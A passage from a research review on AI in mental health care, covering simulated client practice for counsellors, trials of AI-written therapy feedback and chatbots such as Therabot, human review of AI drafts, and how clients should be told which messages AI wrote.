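Training before a live conversation avoids the time pressure of replying and the risk to a real client. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice alone is enough or learners also need feedback on what they write.

The researchers recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain with some background in psychology, counselling, social work or nursing, and less than a year of counselling experience. Each took part in one 75-minute session. After a short tutorial, they chatted for 10 minutes with a simulated client, which gave a starting measure of their skill. They then practised with a second simulated client for 20 minutes. Finally, they chatted with a third for 10 minutes without feedback, so the researchers could measure what they had learned.

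The researchers randomly chose which learners got AI feedback during the 20 minutes of practice. Experienced counsellors had helped to write the simulated clients, which were reluctant to open up and resisted advice. The feedback appeared only after the learner had sent a reply. It identified strengths and weaknesses, explained what the reply should have aimed for, and offered an alternative. For example, when one learner asked whether a client's parents had seen the client's efforts, the software suggested inviting the client to describe those efforts. The learner thought this would make the client think more.

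Software then calculated the share of each learner's replies that used a skill well or, in the case of suggestions, used it badly. The table shows how these shares changed between the first and last chats, in percentage points.

| | Practice alone | Practice plus feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy used well | -9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Reflections used well | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
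| Questions used well | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Suggestions used badly | -5.9 | -5.5 | 0.4 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant. It was fairly large (0.72 standard deviations), but about two-thirds of it came from the decline among people who practised alone. Louie and colleagues also report that the feedback group improved on reflections and questions, but it did not improve significantly more than the other group on either skill.

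The simulated clients probably explain part of the decline. They pushed back against advice, so both groups learned to give less of it. But they did not respond differently when a learner showed empathy, so people practising alone had no reason to keep showing it. The final client was also less open about feelings than the earlier ones. A service that offers simulated clients without feedback could teach its helpers bad habits, particularly if the clients react to some mistakes and not others.

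Practising alone also made people more confident in their listening skills, although their empathy got worse. One learner got critical feedback on six out of seven replies and felt that nothing would ever be right. Another, with experience of addiction work, found it "a little scary" that the software kept recommending empathy in a case where they would have called child protection services. A human supervisor would need to correct that advice before a learner applied it to a real family.

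In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 968 members of the American public. Each participant had three short text conversations with an AI playing someone who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get no feedback, two short teaching videos, comments from an AI coach after each of the first two conversations, or both the videos and the coach's comments.

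A language model scored the conversations on six behaviours, such as acknowledging feelings and giving unwanted advice. Compared with practice alone, the videos improved the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. The share of people who improved by more than measurement error could explain was 2.9% with practice alone, 9.0% with the videos, 21.6% with the coach and 26.3% with both. This supports the finding that practice does little without guidance. It also suggests that services should try brief teaching first, since videos lasting about a minute and a half in total produced more than half the coach's average gain.

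The coach's benefit may be harder for people to notice. In a follow-up, 150 people compared pairs of conversations and chose the more empathic one. Kumar and colleagues' fitted model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differ by one point, and 65% when they differ by five. Coaching raised scores by about 2.9 points on average, so by that model people would prefer a reply written after coaching about 58% of the time, whereas Kumar and colleagues put the figure at about two-thirds.

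### What remains when the AI is switched off

The TalkLife trial didn't show whether HAILEY taught anybody to write better, because the researchers never went on to test the same people without its suggestions. *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its experiment, 43 novice counsellors replied to ten remarks from resistant clients and later revised their replies. The 22 who had AI feedback improved more than the 21 who did not, though the researchers scored the revisions with the model they had developed for assessment and feedback. Because the counsellors were revising the same replies, the experiment shows that feedback can improve a draft, but not that they would handle the next resistant client better.

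The evidence for practice is better, because in both of the larger experiments people wrote their later replies without the AI's help. The gains lasted at least until the next conversation, a few minutes later. Neither experiment tested people again after weeks or months, or with real clients. Louie and colleagues recommend longer studies that also compare AI training with ordinary teaching.

There is even less evidence about skill loss. Nobody appears to have measured whether helpers who use writing suggestions for months get worse at writing on their own. Louie and colleagues cite research in which learners did worse after losing AI support, and Pham and colleagues cite a study of doctors performing colonoscopies that raises a similar concern. These are reasons to test for skill loss in helpers, though writing to a distressed person is very different from spotting a growth on a screen.

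Helpers' own opinions don't settle whether AI help improves their skills. About 70% of the Indian counsellors in the survey said the copilot had improved their skills, and a similar share of HAILEY's users felt more confident afterwards. Yet more than half of the 20 Indian counsellors interviewed worried about losing skills, and one feared being unprepared for telephone calls, where the copilot could not help. People are also poor judges of their own writing. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, 87% of participants thought they had clearly shown understanding, but the language model that scored the conversations scored only 9% as having done so.

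A service could test for skill loss by switching off suggestions for randomly chosen weeks. Human raters who did not know which weeks these were could then compare the messages with those from helpers who had never had suggestions. The test should include new supporters because they may be affected most. They often need months to feel confident, and a trainee who accepts suggestions throughout that time might never get the practice that more experienced colleagues had.

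Until such a test has results, it seems sensible to use the AI mainly to help trainees practise, and to have them write their own message before they see any suggestions. Explaining each suggestion would also help. PeerPen's users could see which words the software suggested changing but had to guess why, which makes it harder to apply the idea to the next message. Explanations take time to read, though, so a supporter with 15 minutes for a review may prefer to study them afterwards.

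### Sameness of wording

Helpers who learn from the same AI might start to sound alike. Kumar and colleagues tested this by comparing each person's messages with the most similar message by somebody else in the same situation, scoring the difference in meaning on a scale where 0 means no difference. Coaching alone did not significantly reduce the difference. Coaching with videos reduced it by 0.024 in the last conversation, and videos without AI reduced it by 0.015. These changes are small, given that typical scores were above 0.4.

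People who had the coach also rarely copied its wording. They used a complete recommended phrase in only 1.3% of conversations, though they repeated at least three consecutive words, such as "it sounds like", in about a quarter. When the researchers asked four language models to do the whole task, the models' replies were much more alike, with average differences of about 0.18 to 0.20.

Some convergence may be harmless. Even before training, the highest-scoring human conversations resembled one another more than average ones did, perhaps because there are a limited number of good ways to invite someone to say more.

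These results apply to practice, where people write every word themselves. None of the studies of HAILEY, PeerPen or the Indian copilot measured whether accepting suggestions makes helpers' messages more alike. One PeerPen user predicted "very monotonous responses" if everyone on Reddit had the tool, and some of the Indian counsellors' complaints about repetition also suggest this could happen.

For a client in guided iCBT, getting much the same message from one supporter every week may matter more than two supporters sounding alike. Kumar and colleagues' measure compares different people, so it would miss this repetition. A service could look for it by comparing each new message with the last few the same client received, both before and after introducing suggestions. It should also compare messages written with suggestions to those built from supporters' existing templates, which may be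 just as repetitive.

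## Supervising AI that writes or talks to clients

When a language model writes the whole message, the helper's job changes from writing to checking, and the service has to decide when to check. A clinician can read every message before the client does, read only the messages that software flags, or read the conversation afterwards and contact the client if something has gone wrong. Later checks slow the service down less but let more of the AI's mistakes reach the client.

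### When to check a message

Having a person read every AI draft before it is sent suits guided iCBT, because clients get about one message a week and don't expect an instant answer. It could also take much less time than writing each reply from scratch. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), four psychologists answered invented messages from clients in an online programme for persistent physical symptoms, taking a median of 18 minutes per reply. If checking an AI draft took 5 minutes, a supporter with 30 clients would save six and a half hours a week.

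Five minutes may not be enough, though. A reviewer can tell from the draft alone whether it is kind and sensible, but has to read the client's homework to notice that the draft ignores the client's mention of having stopped going to work. Reading that homework is a good part of what takes a supporter so long now. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also describes omissions as hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing. Checking still cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

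Hospitals and clinics have tried using AI to draft replies to patients' messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in these pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

Reading only flagged messages takes a clinician far less time than reading all of them. Suppose clients send a chatbot 10,000 messages, 20 of which show real danger. Software that catches 90% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others would give the clinician about 218 messages to read, 18 of them dangerous. That is about 98% fewer messages, but nobody would see the other two dangerous ones. Software can look for a client's mention of suicide or a chatbot's recommendation of a drug, but it is much less likely to flag a reply that is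 polite and plausible but wrong for the particular client.

If the AI holds a live conversation, staff can hardly check every reply before the client sees it. In the trial of a chatbot called Therabot, described below, clients sent an average of 260 messages each. At 30 seconds a reply, checking the chatbot's answers would take more than two hours per client, and someone would have to be on duty whenever a client might write. If staff read the replies afterwards, the client doesn't have to wait, but the work takes just as long unless they read only a sample. The client may also have acted on bad advice before anybody sees it.

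### The Swedish trial of AI-written feedback

In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested the strictest of these arrangements, in which a psychologist read every AI draft before it was sent. They randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety disorder to six groups. Five groups started the same nine-week online programme straight away, and the sixth waited. Four of the five also got written feedback about once a week, after handing in homework.

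| Who wrote the feedback | Who clients were told wrote it | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 |
| AI | Human | 44 |
| Human | Human | 45 |
| Human | AI | 43 |
| Nobody (self-help) | | 44 |
| Nobody (waitlist) | | 43 |

Telling some clients the wrong source let the researchers separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of what clients believed about it. (An ethics authority approved this, and clients agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them.)

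Thirteen therapists, ten of them psychology students in their final semester, wrote the human feedback. OpenAI models, mostly GPT-5.1, wrote the AI feedback, with instructions to match the style and content of a therapist's feedback. To protect privacy, the researchers gave the models only the client's homework answers, without details such as age or gender.

The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68 on which higher scores mean more anxiety. The researchers set the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept from AI feedback, at 3.32 points.

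| Comparison at the end of treatment | Difference in anxiety score | 95% confidence interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI against human feedback, main analysis | 1.15 higher with AI | 3.62 lower to 5.91 higher | 0.10 |
| AI against human feedback, only clients with a final score | 3.12 higher with AI | 1.24 lower to 7.48 higher | 0.28 |
| Told AI against told human | 0.73 lower if told AI | 5.52 lower to 4.06 higher | 0.07 |
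| Any feedback against self-help | 0.96 higher with feedback | 4.69 lower to 6.60 higher | 0.09 |
| Any treatment against waitlist | 13.64 lower with treatment | 9.31 to 17.96 lower | 1.23 |

The programme greatly reduced clients' anxiety compared with waiting. The difference between AI and human feedback was small and not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with AI feedback being worse by as much as 5.91 points, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. A further analysis estimated about a 79% chance that the two were practically equivalent, a 17% chance that AI feedback was meaningfully worse, and a 4% chance that it was meaningfully better.

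The gap was larger among clients who completed the final questionnaire, who scored an average of 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback. The main analysis is more reliable because it also uses weekly scores from clients who later stopped answering. But only 96 of the 176 clients who received feedback gave a final score, so even the main analysis depends heavily on assumptions about the rest.

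The comparison with self-help makes the result harder to interpret, because clients with feedback did no better than clients without it. If the human feedback had no effect in this trial, AI feedback could equal it by also having none. The trial doesn't show that feedback is useless, because only 20 of the 44 self-help clients gave a final score, and they may have been the ones who were coping well alone. Earlier research generally found a modest benefit from guidance, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Still, the trial is better evidence for the programme than for either kind of feedback.

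The researchers planned to enroll 480 clients in the trial but stopped early, which left them only a 50 to 60% chance of showing non-inferiority. They registered the trial in April 2026, eight months after screening began, so outsiders can't use the registry to confirm that they chose the non-inferiority margin and the main analyses before they had any data. One of the researchers, Per Carlbring, has received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback.

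### What clients believed about the feedback

Before treatment, 74% of the people screened found the programme more credible when they imagined feedback from a human than from AI. Yet being told that the feedback came from AI made no detectable difference to symptoms or the alliance. Hlynsson and colleagues therefore suggest that the main barrier to AI support may be people's expectations rather than its results.

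That goes further than the trial supports, partly because many clients didn't believe what they were told. At the end, they rated the source from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Clients who had human feedback and were told so gave an average rating of 58. Those who had AI feedback but were told it was human averaged 35, so they leaned towards thinking it was AI. Few clients seem to have firmly believed that a person was writing, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of that belief.

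Clients' ratings of the alliance rose during treatment and did not differ significantly by who wrote the feedback. Clients who rated it higher in one part of the treatment tended to be slightly less anxious in the next, while lower anxiety did not predict a better alliance later. This fits the supporters' belief that the relationship helps clients improve. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only 86 clients, and the link would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The ratings from clients with AI feedback may reflect a bond with the writer, or just agreement with the programme's goals and tasks, which the questionnaire also covers.

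Clients who received AI feedback reported about as many negative effects as the other clients (4.4 on average, compared with 3.7). The most common was increased anxiety, which is expected in a treatment that asks people to face situations they fear.

### The reviewer who changed nothing

The psychologist who checked the AI's drafts changed none of them. If all 88 clients had handed in homework every week, there would have been nearly 800 drafts, and even with dropout there were probably several hundred.

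The simplest explanation is that the drafts were good. Feedback on CBT homework follows a manual, and the researchers had excluded people at significant risk of suicide, so few messages should have needed urgent judgement. This explanation is also supported by an experiment in which Lamm and colleagues asked 54 experienced clinicians to rate replies to five invented clients, without knowing whether an AI or a psychologist had written them. The AI's replies scored an average of 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality, and the psychologists' scored 3.96. For empathy, the averages were 4.31 and 4.08. Lamm and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a fairly old model that they could run on their own computers, and used its first answer each time.

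The other explanation is that the review was too light to find the drafts' faults. It is unusual for reviewers to make no edits at all. In the clinic pilots described above, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and counsellors on the Indian crisis line substantially rewrote about three in ten. These settings are harder for an AI, since a doctor's reply may depend on test results and a crisis conversation doesn't follow a manual. But one might still expect a psychologist to cut at least one unnecessary sentence from several hundred messages.

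People also find it hard to stay critical of a system that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7% to 19.8%. A psychologist who has approved 200 good drafts in a row is in a similar position when the next one is bad, although checking a letter to a client differs from reading a mammogram, and a good system would make far fewer errors than the experiment included.

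Both explanations could be partly right. Some of the clinicians in Lamm and colleagues' experiment found the AI's replies polished but generic, at times too empathetic, and not challenging enough. Suppose a socially anxious client reports getting through a party by staying in the kitchen, and the AI drafts a warm congratulation. A reviewer looking for errors would approve the draft because it contains none, but a good therapist might also have asked the client about staying in the kitchen.

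Researchers could find out fairly easily which explanation is right. Clinicians could read the stored messages beside the clients' homework, without knowing who wrote each message, and mark any they would have changed. They should read the human therapists' messages too, for comparison, because they would probably change some of those. If they marked few of the AI's messages, the drafts were good. To test the reviewing itself, researchers could mix deliberately flawed drafts in with the real ones and stop the flawed ones before they reached any client. One draft might praise avoidance and another overlook a remark about self-harm. If a reviewer caught most of these but left all the real drafts unchanged, that would be good evidence that the real ones needed no changes. Recording the time spent on each draft would also help, because 20 seconds is too short to read a page of homework.

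Whichever explanation is right, clients received the same words the AI would have sent without a reviewer. For the average client, the trial is therefore closer to a test of unsupervised AI feedback than its design suggests. Hlynsson and colleagues still warn against applying their results to feedback that nobody has reviewed. This caution is sensible because several hundred messages are unlikely to include a dangerous mistake that happens once in several thousand, and preventing such mistakes is a major reason to have a reviewer.

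A service that keeps the reviewer could make it harder to approve drafts without thinking. For example, it could show the reviewer the client's homework and ask them to note the one thing the reply must address before they see the draft. This would take longer than approving a finished message, but the reviewer would have their own view to compare with the draft.

### Approving the words in advance

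A service can also do most of the checking before the conversation starts. ieso Digital Health, a British company that provides typed therapy for the NHS, took this approach with a smartphone programme for generalised anxiety. The AI interprets what a client types and usually picks a reply that clinicians have already written. It composes its own wording only in specific situations. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 299 people who had up to nine weeks to complete the programme.

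This makes an unexpected and harmful reply much less likely, but it also reduces flexibility somewhat. The study recorded no serious adverse events and ten software faults, mainly technical problems or cases where the AI had trouble understanding the client.

People remained involved in other ways. A clinician assessed everyone before they started. Research coordinators phoned each participant every two weeks and sent reminders to those who fell behind. If a call or questionnaire suggested risk, a clinician followed up. Participants could ask to see a clinician at any time and were offered an appointment at the end.

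The researchers matched participants with past NHS patients of similar age, symptoms and physical health, rather than randomly assigning people to groups. The table shows the average fall in GAD-7 score, where a larger fall is better.

| | ieso programme | Face-to-face CBT | Typed CBT | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed enough treatment | 7.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Everyone who began | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 1.9 |

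Among people who completed enough of their treatment, the programme was non-inferior to both kinds of human therapy. This comparison is more favourable to the programme because it leaves out 130 of the 299 participants, and the researchers had to define "enough" differently for each treatment. With everyone included, the programme was still non-inferior to face-to-face CBT but not to typed CBT. Palmer and colleagues describe the result against typed CBT as approaching significance, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.4 to 2.0 points in favour of typed therapy, so typed therapy did somewhat better.

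Matching can't account for everything. People who volunteer to try an app may be keener on apps than the average patient, and participants could earn up to £60 in vouchers, partly for completing modules. ieso also had an interest in the outcome. It developed the programme, ran the study, supplied the typed therapy records and employed members of the research team. Palmer and colleagues say a randomised trial should come next.

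The study reports clinicians' time in more detail than most. Clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes in appointments per participant. The paper's headline figure is that this is up to eight times less than usual, based on a worldwide average of about 15 sessions. It is about four times less than in a typical course of treatment for generalised anxiety in Britain.

Neither figure includes the coordinators' calls. If each participant had four ten-minute calls, the total would rise to 137 minutes and the British saving would be closer to threefold. That is still a large saving, and coordinators presumably cost less than clinicians. But a service that budgeted only for clinicians would be short of staff.

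Clinicians mainly decided who should start the programme and what should happen afterwards, while coordinators provided the regular human contact in between. The initial assessment took 66 minutes on average, and the final appointment averaged 44 minutes for the 173 people who had one. Only 46 people saw a clinician for a review during the programme, and those reviews averaged about five minutes per participant across all 299. Clinicians also withdrew ten people after talking to them, for reasons such as the programme being unsuitable.

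Everyone had the calls, so the study can't show how much they contributed. They may have helped a good deal by making participants feel accountable. ieso could test this by randomly assigning some participants to automated reminders only, with clinicians still following up any sign of risk.

### Reading the conversation afterwards

Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College in the United States, writes its own replies, so it can respond to whatever a client says, but nobody can approve its words in advance. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 106 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder (or a high risk of one) used it for four weeks. They could then continue for another four weeks without daily prompts. Another 104 people were on a waitlist.

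Trained staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, for example because it gave medical advice, they contacted the client to correct it. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how the trial handled signs of danger. When software detected a high-risk message, a flashing button offered the client a direct connection to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted. Therabot kept talking to the client even if they ignored the button and didn't answer the phone. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, thought that cutting them off could do more harm. Some alarms were false, as when a client talked about death without intending to die.

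Staff stepped in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's appraisal of the trial. Clients sent about 260 messages each, so staff intervened roughly once per thousand client messages. If each correction concerned a different person, though, about one client in eight got a reply bad enough for staff to contact them about it. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 clients would have to make more than 1,200 corrections in eight weeks.

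These counts cover only the problems that staff noticed and acted on. They also don't show how quickly staff reached the client, which matters more here because staff didn't check messages before they were sent. Dartmouth notes that use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night, so a similar service would need staff on duty then or have to accept that some corrections would come the next morning.

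Clients with Therabot improved more than those on the waitlist. After four weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waitlist, a difference of about 3.5 points. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22, a difference of about 3.7. Dartmouth's headline figure of a 51% reduction in depression covers only the Therabot group, so it includes improvement that would probably have happened anyway. Therabot also had sizeable benefits for anxiety (0.84 standard deviations at four weeks) and for concerns about weight (0.82).

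The trial shows that Therabot with staff watching is better than a waitlist, which is useful where people wait a year for therapy. Nobody in the trial was assigned to a human therapist, though Jacobson compares the results to the best outpatient therapy. Clients rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as other people rate theirs with human therapists, but people who sign up to try a chatbot may respond to one unusually well. About a quarter of participants were also having other treatment.

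The trial can't show how much the staff added. They probably had little effect on the average symptom score, since most clients never heard from them about a problem. They reduced the harm from a small number of conversations, and a trial with 106 users is too small to measure that. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the trial's first author, said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Models have improved since then, but we can't infer from better average replies how often rare bad ones occur.

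### AI between therapy sessions

In the arrangements so far, the AI writes much of what the client reads, but it can also have a smaller part in therapist-led treatment. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz described one version: a patient leaves a session with an assignment, such as facing a feared situation, and a chatbot guides them through it. The therapist chooses the exercise and can ask about it at the next session.

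Some evidence from group therapy suggests that this can help. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* compared two groups of clients at five NHS services. One group had an AI tool for exercises between sessions, and the other had ordinary CBT worksheets. Clients with the tool attended more sessions, dropped out less and were more likely to improve reliably and to recover. But the study was observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Clients who used the tool more also did better, but they may have used it more because they were already improving.

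The same kind of tool looks less effective without a therapist. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a randomised trial, compared an AI therapy support tool with digital workbooks over six weeks of self-directed use. People engaged more with the AI tool, but their symptoms improved no more than those of people using the workbooks. The students who had a human guide also engaged more without getting better results.

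The therapist may explain the different results, since a therapist can choose suitable exercises, correct misunderstandings and use what the client has learned in the next session. But the difference in study design could also explain them by itself, because the favourable study wasn't randomised and the unfavourable one was. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomise people to the AI tool or to worksheets, both with and without a therapist, and see whether the tool's benefit over worksheets is greater with a therapist.

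### AI inside a therapy session

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When I see Jodie, I feel relaxed*, tried putting an AI in the therapy session itself. Therapists sometimes let a client bring a friend or carer, and the nine therapists interviewed for the study said a good companion mostly sits quietly, nods and makes the client feel safer. The researchers built an animated character called Jodie to play a similar role in sessions on Zoom.

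Fourteen people aged 19 to 28 talked to Jodie about their mood every day for a week. Each then had one session of 20 to 25 minutes with a therapist, with Jodie on screen as a third participant. Jodie chatted with the client for a few minutes beforehand to settle their nerves. Once the therapist arrived, Jodie only nodded and changed expression until the therapist ended the session with the words "Thank you for coming today". Jodie then asked the client how the session had gone. Its conversation followed fixed rules, and a therapist had checked all of its lines.

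Most participants said Jodie didn't distract them, and several felt less nervous. The therapist thought they were less defensive than clients usually are in a first session, and better at describing their feelings. However, there was no comparison group, and the therapist, who had helped plan both Jodie and the session, may have been inclined to see benefits. Talking about their mood for a week might also have made it easier for participants to describe their feelings to a therapist, even if there had been no character on the screen. The participants had no diagnosed disorder and had never had psychotherapy, so they may not resemble the people who usually seek it.

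The strict rules kept Jodie from interfering with the therapist's work, but they also caused most of the complaints. When one participant tried to explain why they were anxious, Jodie repeatedly asked them to pick a number. Another compared it to "a talking questionnaire". Several wanted Jodie to ask questions, give advice or remind them in the session of something they had said during the week. The researchers plan to try a language model, which could do all of this.

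A more talkative Jodie would need more supervision. The therapist valued its silence because there was no other voice to manage, and a therapist who listens to a client while checking what an AI says will probably do both less well. The therapists interviewed already worried that clients come to rely too much on human companions, and one participant asked whether Jodie would still be available after the study. For now, it would be safer to try a language model in the conversations before and after the session, where the therapist could read what it had said without interrupting the client.

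## Telling clients what is AI and who is responsible

Clients can't see how a service supervises its AI. A message looks the same whether the supporter wrote it, edited an AI draft or approved one after a glance, and someone who writes at midnight can't tell whether a person will read the message before morning. The service has to tell clients who or what writes the messages they receive, who reads the ones they send, and who will act in an emergency and how soon.

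### What each arrangement requires

| | AI informs the supporter | AI drafts, the supporter sends | AI talks to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes what the client reads | The supporter | AI first, then the supporter, who can change it | AI, usually with no check beforehand |
| Who reads what the client writes | Software at once, the supporter on the day of the review | Software when it drafts, the supporter before sending | AI at once, staff later and perhaps only in part |
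| Who acts in an emergency | The supporter at the review, or whoever is on duty if software raises an alert | The same people, at the same speed | Staff on duty if software notices, otherwise nobody until a person reads the conversation |

Clients' mistakes about who will respond in an emergency are the most dangerous. Some SilverCloud clients had reported a crisis in messages that nobody would read until the review. An AI that answers within seconds makes this mistake easier, because a quick reply can lead clients to think somebody is there. Services should therefore state the hours when someone is reading, as in "A nurse reads alerts between 8am and 8pm", rather than say "our care team monitors your safety".

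If AI only informs the supporter, the supporter's messages don't need an AI label. But clients should know before they start that software analyses their journal or forecasts their progress, since some will want to write less freely. The service can tell clients that it makes forecasts without showing them their own.

For a draft that a person reviews, a notice to a client in England might read:

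> An AI program drafted this message from your scores and this week's exercises. I read your exercises, checked the draft and decided what to send. I'll next read your messages on Tuesday. If you need urgent help before then, call 111 and choose the mental health option, or call 999 if your life is in danger. You can ask me to write to you without AI. Priya, your supporter

Every sentence of this has to be true. If Priya sees only the draft, she can't say that she read the exercises, and if she has 20 seconds per message, it is misleading to say she "checked" them. The service also needs to ask for consent before it sends the first AI draft, because a client who learns about the AI in week four has had no choice about the first three weeks. Clients who choose messages without AI should not have to wait longer for them. A service that can't offer that choice should say so at the assessment,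 while the client can still go elsewhere.

### How a label changes the value of a reply

Telling people that AI wrote a supportive reply usually makes them value it less. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of experiments, covering nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies about their own emotional situations. AI generated the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written them. Those people rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

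In the first of these studies, with 725 people, the difference in rated empathy was 0.34 standard deviations. This means that about 60 times in 100, someone who believes a human wrote the reply would rate it higher than someone who believes an AI wrote it. A doctoral student repeated the experiment for a class, with a newer model and 272 people, and found a difference of 0.47 (Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). So better models had not removed the effect, at least by late 2025.

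The penalty is less consistent when people judge advice meant for somebody else. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, labelled as written by a person or an AI. Their first experiment, with 641 people, found no significant effect of the label. However, another 288 people could not remember who they had been told wrote the advice, which suggests that the label was easy to miss. The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page beside a small picture of a person or a robot. Participants rated advice labelled as AI lower for overall quality (by 0.26 standard deviations) and for emotional empathy, the sense that the writer shares the feeling (by 0.21). The label had no significant effect on whether the writer seemed to understand the friend's feelings.

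In both experiments, people also preferred the text that AI had written, whatever its label. For overall quality, this advantage was 0.41 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second, larger than the penalty for the label. The researchers had picked the AI texts that seemed most human, so ordinary AI drafts might do worse. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) report a similar preference in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. In four experiments with 556 people, AI replies scored higher for compassion than human replies, including those from crisis responders, even when participants knew which replies came from AI.

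In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in various situations and chose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labelled. Across three studies of 152, 196 and 195 people, they chose the human reply 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human replies they chose. The gap was nearly 0.9 of a point on a seven-point scale in the first study, where student research assistants wrote the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies came from crisis responders and other people whose writing had scored well.

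People in these studies also rated a reply as more empathic when they thought the writer had put effort into it, and this link was stronger for human replies. That could be a problem for a supporter who sends AI drafts, since a client may assume the supporter made no effort to think about them.

The experiment most relevant to drafted messages used medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) labelled the advice as the work of a human, an AI, or a human with AI. In the first study, about 1,050 participants rated the joint work no better than the AI's, and rated both 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations below the human's for empathy and reliability. Unlike Priya's notice, the "human + AI" label doesn't explain what the human did. Whether explaining this helps is an open question, but a service could test it by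 randomly giving clients either a short label or a fuller one, both accurate.

Clinicians seem to have similar preferences. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 Swedish clinicians compared psychological advice from newspaper columnists with advice from an AI. They correctly guessed who wrote each answer only 45% of the time, but in about 94% of cases they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the researchers didn't label the answers as AI or human, so the clinicians may have first decided which answer was better and then assumed an expert wrote it.

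### Ratings, treatment and the case for saying nothing

These experiments mostly measure how people rate a single reply shortly after reading it. In guided iCBT, a client hears from the same named supporter for weeks, and what matters is whether they keep going and whether they get better. In the Swedish six-arm trial, telling clients that the feedback came from AI made no detectable difference to their symptoms, although many doubted what they were told. We can't tell from ratings of a single reply whether the penalty would fade as clients find the messages useful, or grow as they gradually stop feeling answerable to anyone.

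Someone could still argue that a service should not tell clients that it uses AI. If the same words comfort people more when they believe a human wrote them, an AI label makes those words less comforting. This argument is serious, particularly when a human supporter has carefully checked every word.

But it assumes clients won't suspect that AI is involved. Rubin and colleagues found that people who thought AI had helped with a "human" reply rated it as less empathic, though nobody had suggested this to them. Zhao's smaller study found a similar tendency that could have been due to chance. Clients of digital services already wonder whether a person is writing to them, so a service that hides its AI may still lose some of the benefit. Hiding it would also make clients doubt messages that supporters write without AI. And clients who discover the AI later will have reason to doubt whatever else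 the service has told them, including who reads their messages in an emergency.

Rubin and colleagues found that the AI label did most harm to replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. That is another reason to let AI draft only the explanations and leave the personal lines to the supporter. The notice could then show which parts AI drafted and which the supporter wrote.

### Koko's experiment

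Koko is an online peer-support service where people describe a problem anonymously and other users send short replies. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had provided support to about 4,000 people using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, in an experiment covering about 30,000 messages. Peers could ask for an AI draft and then send, edit or discard it. Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages written by people alone, and that response times halved, but Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

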